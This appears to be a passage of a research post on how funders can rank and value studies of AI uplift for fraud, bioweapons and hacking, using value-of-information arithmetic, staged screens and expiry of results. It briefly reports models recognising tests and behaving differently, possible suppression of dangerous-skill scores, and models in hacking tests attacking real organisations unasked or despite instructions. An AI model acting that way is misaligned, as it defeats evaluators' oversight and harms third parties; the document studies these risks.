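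The committee may have had good reasons, since it also considered scientific quality and feasibility. Carlson and colleagues report that 42% of the members who answered a survey supported adding the method to their reviews, 41% were neutral and 17% disagreed. Some researchers complained that the method penalised them for drug prices they couldn't control, and others that it disadvantaged rare cancers. Members struggled to say how uncertain they were about a treatment, so the team surveyed a wider group of specialists, showed them how often past trials had succeeded, and sometimes used SWOG's record instead of opinions. A funder of uplift studies could do the same, but would have far fewer past studies to draw on.

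Fenwick and colleagues recommend treating the failure to use evidence as a separate problem, with its own costs and benefits. If a regulator already has good evidence about A and hasn't acted on it, another study is probably a poor way to persuade them. It may be better to pay someone to help the regulator design the countermeasure.

### Benefits beyond one decision

Romero-Severson and colleagues want uplift studies to describe changes in behaviour and doubt that such studies currently inform any "go/no-go" decision. If they are right, a formula based on one decision leaves out most of a study's purpose.

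Such a study could have at least three other benefits. It could increase public trust by letting people outside AI companies check claims about safety. It could improve methods, as the Cambridge laboratory trial did by showing how rarely novices succeed without AI. Researchers might also find a new countermeasure by observing where attackers get stuck.

The last of these could be valuable for a hypothesis like D. Suppose the study might reveal a countermeasure that costs the same £10 million but averts half the harm instead of a tenth. Using it would gain £7.5 million on average, so a chance of about 13% of finding it would justify the study's £1 million cost. But it might be cheaper to look for a countermeasure directly, for example by interviewing companies that have survived extortion attempts.

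*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on one number, because the information an evaluation provides has several dimensions and comparing evaluations sometimes requires a judgement about which differences matter. If two evaluations are about equally informative for the risk in question, only the less burdensome one is necessary. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much a funder choosing between B and C should pay for a more informative study.

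A funder can instead add the other benefits to the calculation. C's study would rank above B's if its extra benefits were worth £0.7 million more than B's, which is believable for a field with as little evidence as laboratory uplift. But supporters can claim that almost any study will build trust and improve methods, so they can always add enough to rescue a weak proposal. To limit this, the funder should estimate such benefits for every proposal, not only those that need them, and should ask who would use the new method or countermeasure. Claims about public trust deserve particular scepticism, because a study too small to detect uplift may reassure people who ought to be worried.

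### Simpler rules

Funders can get most of the insight without the full calculation. The simplest test is to ask the decision-maker which result would change their choice, and to drop the study if none would. This would eliminate A and D without estimating any probabilities.

When rough numbers are available, the funder can compare each hypothesis's probability with its break-even probability. A study is most useful when the two are close, or when a realistic result could move the hypothesis's probability past break-even. In the example, a positive result multiplies the odds by seven and a null result divides them by three. The study could therefore move C's probability across 8% or B's across 50%, but it could not lower A's to 22%. If the break-even probability is above 100%, as it is for D, the funder should look for a better countermeasure before studying uplift.

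The value of perfect information is the most a study could be worth, and calculating it takes one line of arithmetic. Any proposal that costs more can be rejected without estimating how accurate the study would be. A £25 million trial of C, for example, would be rejected on this basis.

Even a crude value-of-information analysis is better than having no basis for rejecting a study. *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2* covers small studies that test how to run clinical trials better, for example by comparing ways of recruiting patients. The guidance already had five criteria for deciding whether a question needed more research, but evidence was so sparse that they were unlikely ever to lead to a decision to stop. The update therefore added a sixth criterion, based on the value of information. Evidence on uplift is sparse too, so a funder who asks only whether each hypothesis is uncertain and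 important will conclude that almost all of them need a trial.

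## Testing in stages, from cheap screens to full trials

A funder can start by testing a hypothesis cheaply and pay for a more expensive test only if the result leaves the decision open. How much this saves depends on how well the cheap test predicts what people can do with the AI system, and researchers disagree about how well it does.

### The ladder of evidence

In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI models, ranks evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, real-world uplift studies, and actual attacks or near misses. An attack would be the most convincing evidence, but nobody wants to wait for one, and investigators might still struggle to prove that the attacker needed AI. The tier for model tests is broad, so it helps to divide it further.

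| Step | Cost | What a negative result can rule out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Days or weeks of analysts' time | Plans with an impossible step | How much AI adds |
| Benchmark | Tens of thousands of dollars to about $3 million to build, much less to rerun | Models that lack the necessary knowledge | Whether a user can get the knowledge and apply it |
| Expert red-teaming | Weeks of specialists' time | Little, since another prompt might have worked | What the expert could have done without AI |
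| Realistic multi-step tasks | Months of design, then cheap to rerun | Models that cannot help with most of a plan | How real users and victims behave |
| Small human study | Months of work with perhaps 10 to 60 people | Only very large effects | Moderate effects |
| Full trial | About $2 million and more than a year | Effects as large as it was designed to detect | Other actors, other routes and later models |

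Screening hypotheses by argument costs little, but experts' intuitions can be badly wrong. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively. Superforecasters were much closer, at 8% and 16%, but their figures imply that AI doubles the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. So although the virologists were the worst at predicting how often novices succeed, they were arguably the best at predicting how much AI would help, which matters more for an uplift hypothesis.

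Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out uplift hypotheses. If a model clearly lacks some knowledge, it probably can't teach that knowledge to a novice. However, a low score can reflect poor prompting. SecureBio also warns that a developer could suppress performance on a dangerous skill once regulators start acting on the scores, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Scores can also be too high, for example if the answers leaked into the training data.

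Biology benchmarks are much less reassuring than they used to be. METR (2026) points out that AI companies used to rely partly on their models doing worse than experts on these tests, and that models now beat experts on most of them.

Expert red-teaming can show that a model is able to help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes how two RAND scientists demonstrated in December 2025 that commercial models could assist with a difficult stage of making poliovirus. That is worrying, but it doesn't show whether a novice could have followed the advice.

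Small human studies do include the user, but their results are noisy. In Vaccaro and colleagues' table of earlier studies, Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a statistically significant uplift ratio of 2.1 for drafting plans to acquire bioweapons. A later Anthropic report gives a ratio of 1.5 for the same model on the same kind of task, and that result was not significant. A funder whose threshold was at least a doubling would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two reports.

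Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. Before releasing its model Beam, the company tested whether an early version helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 did, a model that anyone can download. The marking scheme listed 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection states that the result isn't statistically significant and covers only one pathogen. The baseline also limits the conclusion, because comparing two AI models can show whether releasing the new one adds risk, but not whether both give novices a large advantage over a search engine. Reflection is now in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

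Even a full trial can mislead. SecureBio warns that if the participants, tasks or duration are slightly wrong, people may read a null result as "no risk" when the trial could never have detected the risk. Officials who worry about people with some training may also dismiss a good trial that tested only novices.

### Proportionality

The European Union has a legal reason to care about which test is enough. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced models to evaluate serious risks, but regulators' demands must be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, by staff of the European AI Office and outside researchers, explains what this requires of an evaluation:

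- It must be *suitable*, meaning that it provides enough information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in performance, relate to a specific risk and follow good measurement practice.
- It must be *necessary*, meaning that no less burdensome evaluation is at least as effective.
- It must be *balanced*, meaning that the burden doesn't clearly outweigh the benefit.

The paper recommends starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive, the scores are near the maximum or the risk looks higher than expected. It illustrates this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the section of code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, and CyberGym covers more flaws but appears to be the most expensive.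 A regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and one of the others only if there are signs of higher risk.

HonestCyberEval is a good screen because it is an easier version of the real task. A model that can't exploit a flaw even when shown where to look is unlikely to manage without that help. A multiple-choice virology test is a different task from growing cells, so we can infer little about laboratory work from a good score. Failing a screen doesn't rule out uplift, since a model that can't complete a hacking challenge might still save a skilled hacker several hours.

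The paper leaves open how to weigh information against burden. A funder with a particular decision in mind could do this by calculating the value of information. That calculation also accounts for the paper's point about precaution, because it gives a missed catastrophe more weight than a wasted test.

### A mid-cost screen for fraud

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a large multi-step screen in its study of fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* covers three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. Police and policy experts advised on which crimes to include, checked the scenarios and helped write the marking schemes. Each crime had versions for three types of criminal: a lone criminal with limited technical skills, a lone criminal with programming or security knowledge, and an organised group.

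Each test took a model through a whole crime, from planning and researching the target to deceiving the victim, avoiding detection and reaching more victims. Each of the six stages had two prompts. The team ran 1,674 of these twelve-prompt sequences across 14 models, for a total of 20,088 evaluations.

Another AI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. The first, actionability, measures whether the answer contains material a criminal could use. A refusal scores 1, generic information 2 and ready-to-use material 4. The second measures whether the answer provides more than a web search would. GPT-4.1's marks for actionability agreed fairly well with those of human experts (0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well than the experts agreed with each other (0.85).

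On actionability, 88.5% of responses scored two or below, and 5.6% scored four or above. On information, 67.5% scored two or below. Models altered to remove their safeguards were much more helpful, with 22.5% of responses scoring four or above on actionability. The researchers conclude that the current risk from text models is relatively minimal.

This is useful evidence about chatbots with safeguards, but it has several limitations:

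- The researchers did not measure the web-search baseline. Experts judged what a search would have found.
- The study covered only text. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that images, audio and video may give different levels of uplift.
- The prompts were fixed in advance. The type of criminal made little difference to the scores, but real beginners and gangs would ask different questions and use the answers differently.
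- The scores combine refusal with inability. Refusals count against a hypothesis about commercial chatbots, but they say little about what a similar model could do without safeguards.

AISI also claims that safeguards, not capability, determine the risk. The study supports this only weakly, because the two models without safeguards were small, with roughly 8 billion and 24 billion parameters. It didn't test a leading model with its safeguards removed.

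AISI's summary adds that the most helpful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's figures. The two altered models accounted for about two of the roughly thirty configurations the team tested. If each configuration received the same number of prompts, they produced only about a quarter of the answers scoring four or above on actionability. AISI may be counting some of Mistral's ordinary open-weight models as weakly safeguarded.

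Of the invented hypotheses, the study is most relevant to A, which is about text models and romance fraud. It provides almost no evidence about B, even though it covers the impersonation of executives, because B is about cloned voices.

### Adding a screen to hypotheses B and C

Suppose a £0.5 million screen is available for hypothesis C, about novices and hazardous laboratory work. It catches 95% of true uplift but wrongly passes 40% of false claims. The funder runs the £8 million trial only if C passes. As before, C has a 5% probability, and its countermeasure costs £40 million and averts £500 million of harm if C is true. If the two tests make their errors independently, the calculation is:

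1. The chance of a pass is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.4275.
2. After a fail, the probability of C is only 0.4%. Even a positive trial would raise it to just 3%, which is below the 8% break-even point, so the funder stops.
3. After a pass, the probability is 0.0475 / 0.4275 = 11.1%, and the funder runs the trial.
4. The chance of both a pass and a positive trial is 0.0475 × 0.7 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.07125. The probability of C is then 0.03325 / 0.07125 = 46.7%, and acting gains 0.467 × £500m − £40m = £193m on average.
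5. If the trial is null, the probability falls to 4%, and the decision-maker does nothing.
6. The whole plan is worth 0.07125 × £193m = £13.8m. Its expected cost is £0.5m + 0.4275 × £8m = £3.9m, which leaves £9.9m.

Running the trial without the screen was worth £4.3 million after costs, so adding the screen more than doubles the net value. Avoiding unnecessary trials accounts for £4.1 million of the improvement. The other £1.5 million comes from better decisions, mainly because the screen removes many claims that would have caused false alarms in the trial.

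| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 50% | 5% |
| After a pass | 70% | 11% |
| After a fail | 8% | 0.4% |
| Net value of trial alone | £5.0m | £4.3m |
| Net value of screen alone | £5.0m | £6.2m |
| Net value of screen, then trial after a pass | £5.1m | £9.9m |

The same screen barely helps B, because B's trial costs only £1 million. Avoiding a third of such trials saves less than the screen costs, though slightly better decisions make up the difference. C therefore now ranks above B. Screening doesn't make the other two hypotheses worth testing. A would still be 43% likely to be true if it failed the screen, so the authorities would act anyway, and D still has no countermeasure worth buying.

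The plan's value depends only partly on the assumption that the screen and the trial make independent errors. Suppose the screen passes every false claim that the trial would wrongly confirm, and the only true claims it rejects are ones the trial would also have missed. Screening would then make the trial's results no more accurate, but the plan would still be worth £8.4 million because the funder would run fewer trials.

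The screen's accuracy matters more. Each extra percentage point of true uplift it catches adds about £157,000 to the plan's value, and each extra percentage point of false claims it passes subtracts about £114,000. The funder would do better to go straight to the trial if the screen caught less than 60% of true uplift, or if it still caught 95% but passed more than about 89% of false claims. A benchmark on which every new model scores highly could easily pass that many.

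C's prior probability also affects the best plan. The advisers' estimates ranged from 1% to 20%:

| C's probability before testing | Best plan | Share of advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | No test and no countermeasure | 19% |
| 1.7% to 7.5% | Screen, then a trial after a pass | 48% |
| Above 7.5% | Screen, then the countermeasure after a pass | 33% |

An adviser in the last group should not want a trial. A pass on the screen would raise their probability above 16%, where the trial is no longer worth £8 million. They should still want the screen, because a fail would show that the countermeasure probably isn't needed.

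### Do screens predict what people can do?

Nobody knows the error rates of real screens for laboratory uplift. Estimating them would require comparing screen and trial results for many hypotheses, and there has been only one large trial. The evidence so far suggests that AI's advantage is much smaller in laboratory work than in tests done on a computer.

The Hindustan Times article reports that leading experts scored 22% on average on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, and that novices with AI scored 28%. The latest models scored 55% to 61% alone. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap between novices with AI and models alone, but the gap suggests that novices fail to use much of a model's ability even when they only have to answer questions.

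Novices still gain a lot on such tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks. That figure comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which had 57 participants, some with experience testing or prompting language models. The best estimate from the 2025 laboratory trial was a factor of only about 1.4.

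The gap may exist because the screens don't test manual skill and so overstate the risk. If that is the main reason, newer models will keep scoring higher without making novices much more dangerous. The people Parry and colleagues surveyed seem to have found this explanation fairly convincing. After learning the result, they expected only 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

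The other explanation is that the trial understates the risk, because it tested novices with models from mid-2025. METR notes that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the AI group showed signs of completing tasks with fewer attempts and finishing some of them earlier, which the main outcome would not measure.

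The best new evidence for this explanation is the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND. Participants had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied set and then join them in the laboratory. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 succeeded, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right fragments and the right method.

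Thirty-one people went wrong on a step that needed no manual skill, compared with 17 who failed after getting that step right. Since models now give better advice, a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

The reanalysis also suggests a limit to that uplift. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. Perfect advice on this step might therefore have doubled the group's success rate from 16% to 32%, though the gain would probably have been smaller, since those who chose badly may also have been clumsier in the laboratory. SecureBio builds benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that the weakness of the 2025 models explains the gap.

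Both explanations are probably partly right. The screens are poor at predicting the size of the uplift, but the 2025 null result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Repeating the trial with the same tasks and current models would test the second explanation directly. Adding a group with some laboratory training would show how much the results depend on manual skill.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating the screens themselves by scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on similar ones. The idea is sensible, but the details need work. In the main text, they suggest that a safe task should explain at least 25% of the variation in results on other tasks, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. In their worked example, a safe task with a similarity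 score of 0.78 has an 88% chance of being a valid substitute, but with the same illustrative parameters, a task with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. Researchers also can't safely measure success on the most dangerous tasks, so they would have to extrapolate from milder ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a threshold. This screen would be very cheap, but the nine published tests they found are too few and too varied to support reliable predictions.

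SecureBio's proposal to find "correlates of uplift" seems more practical for now. The term is an analogy with the blood measurements that predict whether a vaccine will protect someone. Researchers would identify where participants in a trial got stuck, then test whether new models can get people past those points. A good screen for C might be to give a new model the badly worded questions that novices asked in 2025 and have experts mark its advice. Researchers could check whether the screen works by publishing a prediction before the next trial and comparing it with the result.

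### When to move up, stop or act

Before running the screen, as with any study, the funder should write down what decision each result would lead to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* similarly asks AI developers to state which results would establish or rule out a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

Moving to the next stage makes sense when its test could still change the decision and is worth the cost. For C, this is the case if its probability after the screen is between about 3.7% and 16%. The funder can skip a step whose likely results wouldn't change the plan. For example, a study of ten people is rarely worth running as a test of C, though it may be worthwhile as a rehearsal for the trial.

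A pass also makes waiting more expensive. C's probability is then 11%, which is above break-even, so the countermeasure would gain £15.6 million a year on average. If the trial takes a year, the authorities should consider introducing the countermeasure immediately and dropping it if the result is null. This approach works only if they can drop the countermeasure, so it suits a temporary restriction better than a new building.

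The funder should stop after a fail only if the testers seriously tried to get the model's best performance, with the tools and level of safeguards that the hypothesis specifies. For a catastrophic harm, the pass mark should be lenient, because missing a true claim does far more harm than running an unnecessary trial. A fail should also expire, for example when the next major model is released. A pass lasts longer because, as a reader commented on SecureBio's post, if one model gives uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, and the question becomes whether their safeguards work.

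Acting without a trial is right when no likely result would change the decision, as with A, and can be right when the trial would finish too late. METR's proposal to run trials periodically and rely on benchmarks in between applies only when developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it excludes open-weight models.

AI companies have acted on weaker evidence than a trial. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. Among the 65 forecasters who answered both of Parry and colleagues' surveys, the laboratory trial's null result lowered the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them didn't change their estimate. A change that small would not justify removing the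 safeguards unless they were expensive.

Safeguards also take months to build, so METR recommends developing them before a trial shows they are needed. Releasing them early lets developers reduce refusals of legitimate scientific questions, one of the main drawbacks of acting on a false alarm.

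## Dividing a budget and revising the ranking

Funding studies in ranked order until the money runs out can produce a poor set, because each study is ranked on its own. Two high-ranking studies may answer nearly the same question, and one large trial may use up money that could have funded several small ones.

### Correlated hypotheses

Suppose the funder adds two hypotheses to the invented list. E is that voice cloning helps criminals impersonate people's relatives, and F is that chatbots help beginners with invoice fraud. A trial of either costs £1 million, the same as a trial of B, which is about cloning executives' voices. Valued separately, the trials are worth £5.0 million for B, £3.5 million for E and £2.0 million for F, after costs. A funder with £2 million would therefore pick B and E.

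But B and E both depend on whether a cloned voice can hold a convincing conversation by phone. Suppose each has a probability of 50%, and experts think E is 80% likely if B is true and 20% likely if B is false. A test of B has a 40% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of B to 88% and that of E to 73%. A null result would lower them to 25% and 35%.

E's countermeasure costs £15 million and averts £30 million of harm if E is true, so it is worth buying when E's probability is above 50%. After a positive result for B, the authorities would buy this countermeasure and gain 0.725 × £30m − £15m = £6.75m on average. The information B's trial provides about E therefore adds 0.4 × £6.75m = £2.7m to the trial's value.

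A trial of E would be worth £4.5 million by itself, but B's trial already provides £2.7 million of that. Adding E's trial gains only £1.8 million, or £0.8 million after its cost. F has nothing to do with cloned voices, so adding its trial still gains £2.0 million after its cost. B and F are the better pair by £1.2 million.

Hypotheses can also share a bottleneck. If three routes to a biological weapon all require a novice to grow cells, strong evidence that AI doesn't help with that step would make AI uplift less plausible on all three. A null result on a step that only one route needs would be much weaker evidence about the others. A funder can find these links by also asking experts, for each pair of similar hypotheses, how likely one would be if the other turned out to be true.

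### Shared studies and large trials

Correlated hypotheses are often cheap to test together because they can share participants, facilities and an ethics board's approval. Some of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed also want groups of organisations to build shared libraries of test tasks, which one thought would bring "huge economies of scale". Another suggested using staggered launches of AI products as natural experiments, since companies often can't give everyone a new product at once. For fraud, researchers could check whether reported losses rise first in the places that get the product first.

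When studies share participants, people who do several tasks get tired or better with practice. If members of a shared control group find a way to use AI, that can spoil every result. Low cost also doesn't make a study informative. Even if E's trial were free, it would add only £1.8 million to B's, which is less than F's adds after subtracting its full cost.

Now suppose the budget is £9 million. The highest-ranked plan tests hypothesis C, about novices and hazardous laboratory work, with a £0.5 million screen, followed by an £8 million trial if C passes. The funder must reserve £8.5 million for this plan, which leaves £0.5 million, too little for any other trial.

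| Plan | Money the funder must have available | Expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| C's screen, then its trial after a pass | £8.5m | £9.9m |
| Trials of B, E and F | £3m | £10.5m |
| Trials of B, E and F, plus C's screen without its trial | £3.5m | £16.7m |

In the last plan, the authorities introduce C's countermeasure without waiting for a trial if C passes the screen. This plan produces the largest gain, although it omits the most informative study of the top-ranked hypothesis and leaves £5.5 million unspent.

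With £9.5 million, the funder could reserve enough for C's trial, run B's trial as well, and fund E and F only if C failed the screen. That would gain about £19.2 million. The extra £0.5 million of budget is therefore worth £2.5 million, so the funder should ask for it before giving up C's trial. The funder could find this by comparing every affordable combination of studies in a spreadsheet, but not from a ranking. The comparison is practical because ten proposed studies make only 1,024 combinations.

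### How results go out of date

A negative finding applies only to the models that researchers tested and may not hold for newer ones. In hacking, it can become outdated within months. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether their results reflected a faster trend or a single jump.

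At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows almost sixfold in a year and about 2.4-fold in six months, which is roughly the delay between the end of the Cambridge laboratory trial's fieldwork and its publication.

AISI made those estimates with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published that summer, found that for models from the previous year the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Other researchers' estimates are similar to AISI's earlier ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive hacking since 2024.

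These figures suggest that a funder should distrust a negative finding about hacking after six months to a year. They can't show exactly when an uplift study goes out of date, because they measure models working alone on narrow tasks, only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and none of the tasks involves laboratory work.

A test that AISI published in December 2026 shows how quickly a negative finding can become outdated. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, failed every time. GPT-6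 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

The test was a screen rather than an uplift study. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI switched off the models' safeguards, had nobody defending the network and did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI intended. The error weakens any conclusion about real networks, but if all three models faced it, it doesn't explain why one model failed and its successor succeeded.

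A result can become outdated even without a new model. After first testing Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which became the first to complete another simulated attack, Cooling Tower. A larger computing budget can also make a result outdated, since no model completed an easier simulation, The Last Ones, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

Positive findings, like a pass on a screen, usually last longer than negative ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that completing a task shows conclusively that a model can do at least that much. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

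A positive finding about uplift is less durable than one about a model's ability, because uplift also depends on the baseline, the safeguards and the victims' defences. If free search engines become as helpful as the chatbot in the study, the chatbot no longer provides uplift, but the danger remains. Better safeguards can also reduce uplift, but perhaps only until open-weight models catch up. In July 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A conclusion that safeguards make a capability safe may therefore need rechecking within six months.

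### Discounting a study's value

A funder can allow for expiry by multiplying a study's value by the share of the decision period in which its answer will be both available and still correct:

*discounted value = full value × useful months / months in the decision period*

A study's result becomes useful when the researchers report it, but it starts to become outdated earlier, when they choose which AI models the participants will use.

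Suppose the decisions about B and C each cover the next two years, and a result stays useful until 12 months after the researchers choose the models. They choose B's models in month 3 and report in month 5, so the result is useful for ten months. They choose C's models in month 6 and report in month 14, so the result is useful for only four months.

| | B's trial | C's trial (without a screen) |
|---|---|---|
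| Full value over two years | £12m | £24.6m |
| Useful months, if the result lasts 12 months | 10 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Discounted value | £5.0m | £4.1m |
| After the trial's cost | £4.0m | −£3.9m |
| Useful months, if the result lasts to the end | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Discounted value | £9.5m | £10.3m |
| After the trial's cost | £8.5m | £2.3m |

C's trial is worth its cost only if its result lasts to the end of the two years. Which half of the table applies depends on which result would change the decision. Without a study, the authorities would do nothing about C, so all of the trial's value comes from the chance of a positive result. That result will probably last, so the lower half is the better guide. If the authorities would otherwise act, the value comes from a null result that lets them stop. That result is less likely to last, so the upper half is more realistic. Studies meant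 to reassure people therefore deserve a heavier discount than studies meant to raise an alarm.

### Designs that last longer

Testing the strongest available model helps because a null result for that model usually applies to weaker ones too. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that in its first year the institute focused on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. For a long trial, researchers should choose the models as late as possible. They should also allow generous computing budgets, because a null result that depends on a low spending limit becomes less relevant as prices fall.

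Researchers can also record measures that will help them compare later models. A single pass rate is a poor choice for this. AISI recommends reporting how performance changes as the computing budget rises, which shows whether a model had reached its limit or ran out of tokens. In an uplift study, researchers could record where each participant got stuck and keep the questions participants asked, so that someone can put the same questions to later models.

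A trial should include at least one task that almost nobody can complete today, so that it can still measure improvement in later models. AISI can track trends because it has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest cyber tasks every time, so those tasks could no longer measure how much better the next model was.

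Repeating a small core study is the most direct way to keep a result current. A funder might test 60 people on one difficult step every six months, giving half of them the latest model. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, such a study has an 87% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 40%, but only a 29% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Each round is therefore useful for detecting large changes, and combining several rounds can show smaller ones.

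The baseline can also shift between rounds. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. If researchers compare each new model only with the tools available at the time, they may miss a large change in what people can do. Keeping one group on a fixed set of older tools would help. A guarantee that the developer will keep the old model available would also help, because researchers could then test it alongside the new one.

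### When to rank again

A funder should decide in advance which events will trigger a new ranking, and which estimates to check after each:

| Trigger | What to check |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of an old one | Negative findings about earlier models |
| A jump on a screen | Every hypothesis that depends on the same skill |
| A credible incident | Plausibility, and whether the list lacks a hypothesis |
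| A new countermeasure | The break-even probability |
| A deadline set, moved or missed | Whether each study would finish in time |

AISI's cyber tests show how a sharp rise in screening results can lead to harder tests and revised risk estimates. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built a series of harder simulations, including Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. After the Astra models solved Zero Energy too, AISI planned a version with stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result also prompted the National Cyber Security Centre to advise organisations to treat any cyber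 risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. A ranking of hacking hypotheses based on 2025 estimates should be treated as outdated too.

An incident can show that the list is incomplete. Several times in 2026, AI systems taking part in hacking tests attacked real organisations without being asked to. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a new, entirely simulated evaluation of whether a model would do this. A list of uplift hypotheses would not have included this behaviour, because it involves no malicious user.

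A new countermeasure can make a hypothesis worth acting on without making it worth studying. Studying D, the hypothesis about coding agents and extortion, had no value because the only countermeasure cost more than it saved. Suppose someone finds one that still costs £10 million but averts £25 million of harm if D is true. Its break-even probability is 40%. D is 70% likely to be true and would still be 44% likely after a null result, so the authorities should buy the countermeasure without a study.

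Studies already under way may still be worth finishing after the ranking changes. Suppose researchers have spent half of the £8 million for C's trial when new evidence lowers C's probability from 5% to 3%. The trial is now worth £5.8 million, which is too little to justify starting it but enough to justify spending the remaining £4 million. A funder should also review the ranking at fixed intervals, perhaps every six months, because many small changes can add up without any of them triggering a review.

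### Money for harms with no precedent

Methods that start from past incidents favour common scenarios, so a funder could reserve part of the budget for harms that nobody has seen. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave AISI the aim of ensuring that Britain and the world are "not caught off guard" by AI progress. AISI thinks past incidents are valuable for designing tests but can't be enough. In Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI calls spotting failures that earlier models did not show "an urgent and open technical question".

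The surprise over Zero Energy is weaker support for a reserve than it seems, because AISI was already studying network attacks and underestimated how fast models would improve at them. Better forecasts and more frequent rankings would help with that kind of surprise, whereas a reserve is for harms missing from the list.

The main argument against a reserve is that the funder has no good way to choose what to spend it on. Without a past case, estimates of plausibility and impact are little more than guesses, and the money may go to whoever describes the most frightening scenario. A reserve also takes money from studies with a known benefit, though the loss may be small. In the invented example, the best plan for £9 million leaves £5.5 million unspent, so a 10% reserve would displace no studies. With a budget of £3.5 million, any reserve would force the funder to drop a trial, but it would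 drop E's, which adds only £0.8 million.

A small reserve therefore seems worthwhile, although no calculation supports a particular percentage. It should fund cheap work, such as open-ended red-teaming or asking police and laboratory staff what they would try, rather than a full trial. Once this work produces a claim with a definite actor, task and baseline, the claim can be ranked against the others for funding from the main budget. Capping each grant would also prevent the whole reserve from being spent on one vivid story.

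### Outside review

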